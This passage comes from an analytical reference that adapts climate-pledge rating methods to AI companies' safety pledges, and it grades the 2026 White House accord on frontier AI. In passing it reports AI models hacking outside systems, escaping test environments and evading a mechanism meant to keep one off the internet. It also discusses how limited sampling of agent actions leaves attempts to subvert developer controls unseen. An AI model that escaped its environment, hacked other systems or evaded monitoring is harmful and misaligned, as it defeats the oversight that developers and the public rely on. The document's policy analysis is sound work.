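The redactions are a more immediate problem. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but METR had the right to say so and to say whether its findings depended on what was missing. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A rater could give more credit to claims confirmed on published evidence than to claims confirmed on evidence the rater cannot see, and more credit to both than to the company's word.

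### Validating claims one at a time

The missing standard matters less if evaluators test specific claims instead of certifying that a company is safe. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' own safety claims and report the results publicly. One claim in Apollo's pilot with OpenAI is that models have not tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the group's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

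A claim like this is much easier to disprove than to confirm. Suppose a model attempts subversion once in every 100,000 sessions, and evaluators examine 20,000 sessions chosen at random. Even if they recognise every attempt they see, they have an 82 percent chance of finding none. Validators who find nothing should therefore publish how much they searched, and a rater should not record the claim as simply "true".

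Evaluators also need comparable methods. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of the AI company Hugging Face, has said inconsistent methods make results difficult to compare, according to EconoTimes. She also warned that testing a model alone can miss the effect of the surrounding software that turns it into an agent. A claim should name the whole system, because otherwise a company could validate a model and then deploy it with much better tools.

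The depth of a check matters too. AVERI, a nonprofit founded by OpenAI's former policy chief, has proposed a scale of "AI Assurance Levels". Fortune (2026) describes Level 1 as some outside testing with limited access, similar to what AI companies allowed at the time. If raters printed the assurance level beside each validated claim, readers would not mistake a brief test for a full investigation.

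### How often should companies renew their pledges?

Countries submit new climate plans every five years, and SBTi's near-term targets also last five years. At today's rate of carbon dioxide emissions, the planet warms by about 0.1 °C in that time. A government's plan may be inadequate when it expires, but the problem it addresses will be much the same.

AI changes far more in five years. METR's time horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months. The table shows how much they would grow between reviews at that pace and at half that pace.

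| Time between reviews | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 5 years | about 100,000 times | about 320 times |

Neither trend can be relied on to continue smoothly for five years, and a tenfold longer horizon does not mean ten times the danger. But even at the slower pace, each yearly review would compare a company's safeguards with models that had changed a great deal since the previous review.

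The work involved limits how often evaluators can review a company. METR's autumn assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included around fifteen interviews. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, almost four months after the date the review covered. At the recent pace, the models' time horizons would have roughly doubled by then. With quarterly reviews, evaluators would have to start the next assessment before the company could respond to the last one.

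Six months between reviews is a reasonable compromise. It leaves about three months for an assessment and three for the company to act on it, and it matches the upper end of the three to six months that Anthropic has promised between risk reports. A review should come sooner if a company crosses a capability threshold, has a serious incident or weakens its framework. If evaluators become much faster, perhaps with the help of AI, the regular interval should be shorter.

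Reviews should happen on a regular schedule as well as when new models are released, since a company may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it. METR already takes this approach. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed companies based on their most capable internal models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically.

A rating should expire after six months, but the pledge should remain in force until the company openly replaces it. If pledges lapsed automatically, a company could escape a demanding one by waiting. A company that refuses a new review should lose its rating. Frequent renewal would give companies more chances to weaken their pledges, so raters should compare each new version with the strongest earlier one as well as the latest.

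### Fair shares

AI has no total amount of permissible risk to divide among companies, and the risks from different companies cannot be added together. Choosing a principle of fairness would not solve this, because an analyst who decided that a developer with half the world's AI chips should bear half the responsibility would still have no total from which to calculate that half.

Money is easier to divide. Companies could pay for independent evaluators through a common fund, each contributing in proportion to its revenue. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, which gives a rough idea of how large the fund might need to be. If it needed $70 million and three developers had revenues in the ratio 5:3:2, they would pay $35 million, $21 million and $14 million. The developers would still argue about whether revenue was the right measure, but they would be arguing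 about how to share a known cost. The fund would also make evaluators less dependent on any one company.

### The aggregate gap

UNEP calculates the emissions gap by comparing the emissions projected under countries' pledges with the level consistent with a temperature goal. AI raters have no equivalent of either number. Averaging companies' safety scores would be misleading in any case, because criminals need only one poorly protected model, even if nine out of ten companies secure their weights.

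An annual report could instead list important precautions and show how many developers have promised each one and which have not. This would reveal any precautions that nobody has promised. SaferAI found, for instance, that no company specified how often its safeguards could fail. For precautions that work only if everyone adopts them, the report should give most prominence to the weakest company. But the list could not show how close the industry was to being safe, which is the main thing the emissions gap shows about climate.

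### Is climate a poor model to copy?

One objection to borrowing climate rating techniques is that climate pledges have not stopped global warming. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, points out that it took 21 rounds of climate conferences to produce the Paris Agreement, whose emissions targets are not binding. Perlo concludes that governments should start negotiating enforceable AI agreements early, before scientists agree on how severe the risks are. This is a strong argument against relying on voluntary treaties, but weaker evidence against the accuracy of the Climate Action Tracker's ratings, since a country can be rated correctly and still miss its targets. The slow progress is still a reason to expect less from ratings, because governments have had independent grades since 2009 and the emissions gap remains large.

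The American withdrawals also showed that a country can leave the Paris Agreement with few consequences. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out. This difference matters mainly to people who design treaties. A company cannot withdraw from a rating that uses public documents, although it can publish less. Withdrawal is a much bigger problem for validation, because evaluators inside a company need its permission. If Anthropic or OpenAI ended that access, a rater could record that it had ended but could not replace the evidence.

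Every economy emits greenhouse gases, but only a few companies build frontier AI. Perlo notes that a few countries, mainly the United States and China, control the most advanced development, and thinks India, Russia and Brazil are unlikely to matter in AI the way they do in emissions. A treaty would need fewer parties to agree, but each refusal would matter more, and the two most important countries are military rivals. Having few developers is mostly an advantage for raters. The Net Zero Tracker's volunteers can spend only a little time on each pledge, whereas an AI rater could study a dozen developers closely and publish the details. With so few companies, though, industry averages mean little, and raters can't use statistics to learn which pledges work.

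The objection that most affects rating methods is AI's speed. Perlo argues that international governance does not move as fast as AI will. Ratings are quicker to produce than treaties, but they face a related problem. A country that misses its climate target causes a little more warming, and analysts can measure the shortfall before the next round of pledges. An AI company might look safe for years and then have one catastrophic failure. Its earlier record would have been poor evidence of its safety, and lowering its grade afterwards would be too late to help.

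Smaller AI incidents can serve as warnings and prompt companies to promise more. Altman, for example, made his pledge of access after details emerged of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems. But raters cannot count on a warning before every serious harm, so they should give more weight than climate raters do to precautions a company has in place before it needs them, and less to a long record without accidents.

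## How would the 2026 White House accord score under these methods?

On 29 September 2026 President Trump had lunch at the White House with leaders of the largest American technology companies, and six of them signed a one-page promise about controlling frontier AI. It has two names. The document is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but many press reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" here simply means AI. Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term on the same day.)

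Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. The White House now lists SpaceX instead of xAI because xAI has become part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch, as Stan reports in *‘This is a start’* (2026). Five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index signed. The other four are Mistral and three Chinese developers.

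Zuckerberg, one of the signatories, wrote the first draft. According to Stan, he had the idea while talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Huang and administration officials reportedly helped shape it.

### Four layers and five dates

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) follows the text closely. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

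1. **Internal controls** that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking into other systems
2. **An internal team** that checks whether these controls work and makes sure someone fixes any problems
3. **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** that also assesses whether the controls work
4. **An independent committee of the board** that oversees the other three layers and receives their reports

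The hacking clause responds to recent events. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which their models reached beyond a test environment, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they accepted that turning the four layers into law might eventually make sense. No law currently backs them. Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the accord "morally binding".

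The September text had no dates. In mid-October the administration's AI task force began work under a 120-day deadline and told developers to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines, but Semafor still called the agreement a "nonbinding accord" (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The table follows Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

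| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a roadmap for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance (an aim only) |

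The last item is weaker than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting, so a company that tries to arrange one and fails has still kept its commitment.

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. At that pace, an auditor hired on 31 December would report in mid-March, so a board committee that met in January would probably have no new audit to read.

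The September text calls for an "independent external auditor", but the White House's December statement says only "external auditor". This may just be shorthand, but a rater should record the difference and hold the companies to the stronger September wording. The December statement is stronger in another respect, because it gives the board committee the specific job of reviewing compliance with the accord.

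### The integrity checklist

The grades from here on are this reference's own illustration of the methods. Another rater could reasonably choose different criteria or weights.

A pledge gets one point for each item it meets, half a point for each it partly meets, and nothing for the rest. The share of possible points earned determines the grade: A for at least 80 percent, B for at least 60, C for at least 40, D for at least 20, and F for anything lower. Quotations come from press accounts of the accord and of the December statement.

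| Item | Words that decide it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Formal status | "each of our companies are committed to doing this" | Met |
| Risks covered | "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" | Partly met |
| Models covered | "during training and deployment" | Partly met |
| Dates | Four firm deadlines, but "will aim to" for the board meeting | Partly met |
| Published plan | A "roadmap and timeline", due on 31 December | Not met yet |
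| Public reporting | The board committee will "receive reports" | Not met |
| Conditions | "Regardless of whether this is required of companies" | Met |

The accord scores 3.5 out of 7, or 50 percent, a C. It would fail under the Net Zero Tracker's rule that a pledge must meet every criterion.

Three of these results depend on how strictly a rater reads a few words. "Areas like" leaves open whether a company has to monitor anything beyond the three dangers listed. "Training and deployment" covers a model used only by the company's own staff if internal use counts as deployment, which the accord does not settle. The deadlines are mostly firm, but they are for setting up the audits, not completing them.

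The accord fails most clearly on reporting. The signatories say that the four layers will give the public confidence in the technology, but every report goes to the board. The government's task force has separately told developers to report incidents, but that does not oblige anyone to tell the public.

The accord does well on conditions because it has no clause that allows a company to weaken its controls when a rival does. That is better than the "marginal risk" clauses in some companies' frameworks. But the accord also never requires a company to stop training or selling a model, so it contains no burdensome duty that a company would want to escape.

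The December deadlines raised the accord's score but not its letter grade. In September, it would have received no points for dates and scored 3 out of 7, or 43 percent, which is also a C.

### What does "as intended" mean?

The checklist omits what may be the accord's biggest weakness. The internal team and the outside auditor both check whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do.

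Suppose a company builds a system to examine 1 percent of the actions its AI agents take. The system works perfectly, and the auditor confirms this. The company has satisfied the third layer, although nobody examines the other 99 percent.

Unlike SBTi's validators, the accord's auditors have no published minimum to apply. They will have only the minimum standards due on 31 January, which the White House describes as "internal". If each company writes its own, two companies could both pass an audit even though one's standard is far weaker than the other's. The regular meetings could eventually produce a shared standard, but there is no deadline for one.

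### Why practice has no grade yet

None of the deadlines had passed by early December, so the companies' practice remains unrated. From February, a rater could check 30 results, five for each of the six companies, and record each as kept, broken or unknown.

Many of the accord's scores may be unknown, because only the roadmap has to be public. A company can form a team, hire an auditor, adopt standards and convene a board committee without telling anyone. If all six companies kept all five promises but published only their roadmaps, outsiders could confirm six of the 30 results.

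Raters should decide now what will count as an external auditor. Anthropic could point to METR, and OpenAI to the four groups it announced in November. These are evaluators, not auditors in the accounting sense, but the September text allows either. The requirement that they assess the company's controls is harder to meet. Transluce's study of OpenAI's alignment tests covers only a small part of those controls, while the attack by METR and Redwood Research staff on OpenAI's monitoring system comes much closer to what is required. Raters shouldn't read "hire" as excluding an unpaid evaluator such as METR, which is more independent than a paid firm would be.

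Raters should also decide what counts as breaking the hacking clause. If a signatory's model gets into another organisation's systems in January, a strict rater would say the company failed to "ensure" that its models do not hack. The company could reply that it promised controls and had them. A sensible compromise is to record the incident immediately, and call the promise broken if the company ignored warnings or left a known gap open.

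### Comparison with the best signatory

The next grade, adapted from SaferAI's peer ceiling, compares the accord with the best that any signatory already does or has promised. It uses eight practices and omits public reporting, which the checklist already covers.

| Best existing practice | Example | Does the accord promise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for specific dangers | Most signatories | Yes |
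| Capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards | Most signatories | No |
| Halting a release over safety concerns | OpenAI | No |
| A senior person responsible for managing risk | Anthropic | No |
| Assessment by outsiders | Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes |
| Access for outsiders similar to that of the company's own risk staff | Anthropic | No |
| Published findings that the company cannot veto | Anthropic | No |
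| A board-level body that receives outsiders' findings | OpenAI | Yes |

The accord promises three of the eight, or 38 percent, which is a D. Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the lunch. But the accord requires companies only to fix problems with a model, which they could do while continuing to sell it.

A single change in scoring or in one company's practice could raise this D to a C. A rater who gave half a point for the internal team, on the grounds that someone must lead it, would get 44 percent and a C. The accord would also get a C if Anthropic ended METR's special access. No signatory would then offer anything comparable, so that row would disappear and the accord would promise three practices out of seven. Its grade would rise even though its text had not changed and the industry had become less open.

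### What does it add?

The accord's depth depends on what the companies were already doing when they signed.

The first layer adds very little. All six companies already had safety frameworks, and five had made the 2023 White House commitments, which included internal and external red-teaming for biological and cyber risks (White House, *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI*, 2023). Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, confirms that leading developers have such controls but adds that they do not always work. The OpenAI model behind the attack on Hugging Face got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet.

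For this reason the other layers, which check whether controls work, are more valuable. The accord's auditors would look for failures in the company's own monitoring, which differs from red-teaming and which fewer companies had promised to give to outsiders. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits and clear decision-making authority, though it credited Anthropic with a commitment to third-party audits. METR describes three companies' policies that stated an intention to explore oversight by third parties or boards, and a promise to hire an auditor by a particular day is a real advance on that.

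The internal team could also matter, depending on how much power it gets. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the lunch, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Staff had noticed the danger, so a second team that executives could ignore would not have helped. The accord says companies must empower their teams but does not give the teams any specific power, such as the right to delay a release or go directly to the board.

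The accord therefore probably requires little of Anthropic and more of Google, Meta and xAI, which scored below 20 percent for governance in SaferAI's 2025 ratings. The accord gets no separate grade for depth because its effect is too hard to isolate. For example, OpenAI might have made its November agreements with evaluators anyway, since Altman had separately promised them access.

### Two ways to combine the grades

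Two rules give an overall grade. The first converts the available grades to numbers (A is 4, B is 3, C is 2, D is 1 and F is 0) and averages them. If the average falls between two letters, it gives the poorer one, as the Climate Action Tracker does. The second rule takes the poorest grade.

The accord's text is the same for every company, but each company's roadmap and standards will become part of its commitments. From February, the overall grade can therefore differ between companies. The table shows one company's grade today and in three possible scenarios for February.

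| Situation | Checklist | Best signatory | Practice | Average | Poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early December 2026 | C | D | Unrated | D (1.5) | D |
| Misses every deadline | C | D | F | D (1.0) | F |
| Meets every deadline and publishes a clear roadmap | B | D | A | C (2.7) | D |
| Also adopts capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards | B | C | A | B (3.0) | C |

Averaging gives the same D to a company today and to one that goes on to miss every deadline. It is also generous to a company that does exactly what it promised, which rises to a C, close to a B, mainly by keeping promises that may have required little of it. Downs and colleagues warned about this mistake, and including practice in an average builds it into the grade.

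Taking the poorest grade exposes the missed deadlines but can hide progress. The third company has hired an auditor, convened its board committee and published its plans, yet its overall grade is still the D it had in December. Its managers could reasonably see little point in having done the work. The rule is also very sensitive to the least well-supported judgement, which is whether the internal team earns the extra half point. If it did, the December grade would become a C under both rules.

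Printing all three grades would be much better than printing only one. A rater who has to print a single grade should probably use the lowest, because a good record of meeting deadlines does not make up for a weak promise.

### What would change the grades by February 2027?

| Grade now | Evidence that would raise it | Evidence that would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist: C | A roadmap that names the controls, their dates and who is responsible (B). Public summaries of audits and a date for the first one as well (A) | No roadmap, and a new clause that lets companies match rivals' weaker safeguards (D) |
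| Best signatory: D | Minimum standards that say which test results require stronger safeguards (C). Auditors free to publish without a veto as well (B) | Auditors and board committees that both turn out not to be independent (F) |
| Practice: unrated | Proof that a company completed at least four of the five tasks (A) | Proof that it completed none (F) |

A company's announcement that it has hired an auditor would show that it met the deadline. To judge the quality of the audit, a rater would need the auditor to state what it can examine, whom it can interview and what it may publish. For the board committee, the useful evidence is the names of its members, their ties to management and the date of the meeting.

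A company that published only its roadmap would have four unknown results. A rater should leave it unrated in February and list those four beside its name. If the company had published nothing more by the next review six months later, the rater could reasonably count all four as broken. This would give companies that want a good grade a reason to publish more than the accord requires.

The task force's 120-day deadline falls around mid-February. If the task force publishes what the companies have told it, a rater could fill many of the gaps without depending on six separate announcements.

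### A useful start or self-policing?

Supporters of the accord mostly describe it as a first step. Zuckerberg said it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Amodei, who wants companies to slow down, also called it a start, while Pichai called the moment "historic and consequential", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the framework "in many ways a positive step" that leaves some questions unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety.

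Trump used the critics' term as praise, telling reporters that he saw "tremendous self-policing". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, is sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing. He pointed to the recent hacking incidents and warned that the consequences will grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks.

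The December deadlines support the first view. In just over nine weeks, the companies went from a text without dates to five specific tasks, four of them firm. The accord also brought in xAI, which had not joined the 2023 commitments. It gives outsiders something definite to check.

However, the critics are right that the companies hold the power. Each company sets its own controls, chooses its own auditor and decides what the public hears, and it faces no penalty under the accord if the auditor finds a serious fault. An outside auditor makes this more than pure self-policing only if the auditor can speak publicly or the board is willing to act.

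Whether the accord leads to binding rules is harder to predict. The signatories left room for legislation, but Trump promised on the day of the lunch that he would never "stifle" the technology. The 2023 commitments are a discouraging precedent. The companies that made them intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but three years later the White House responded to a series of AI hacking incidents with another voluntary accord.
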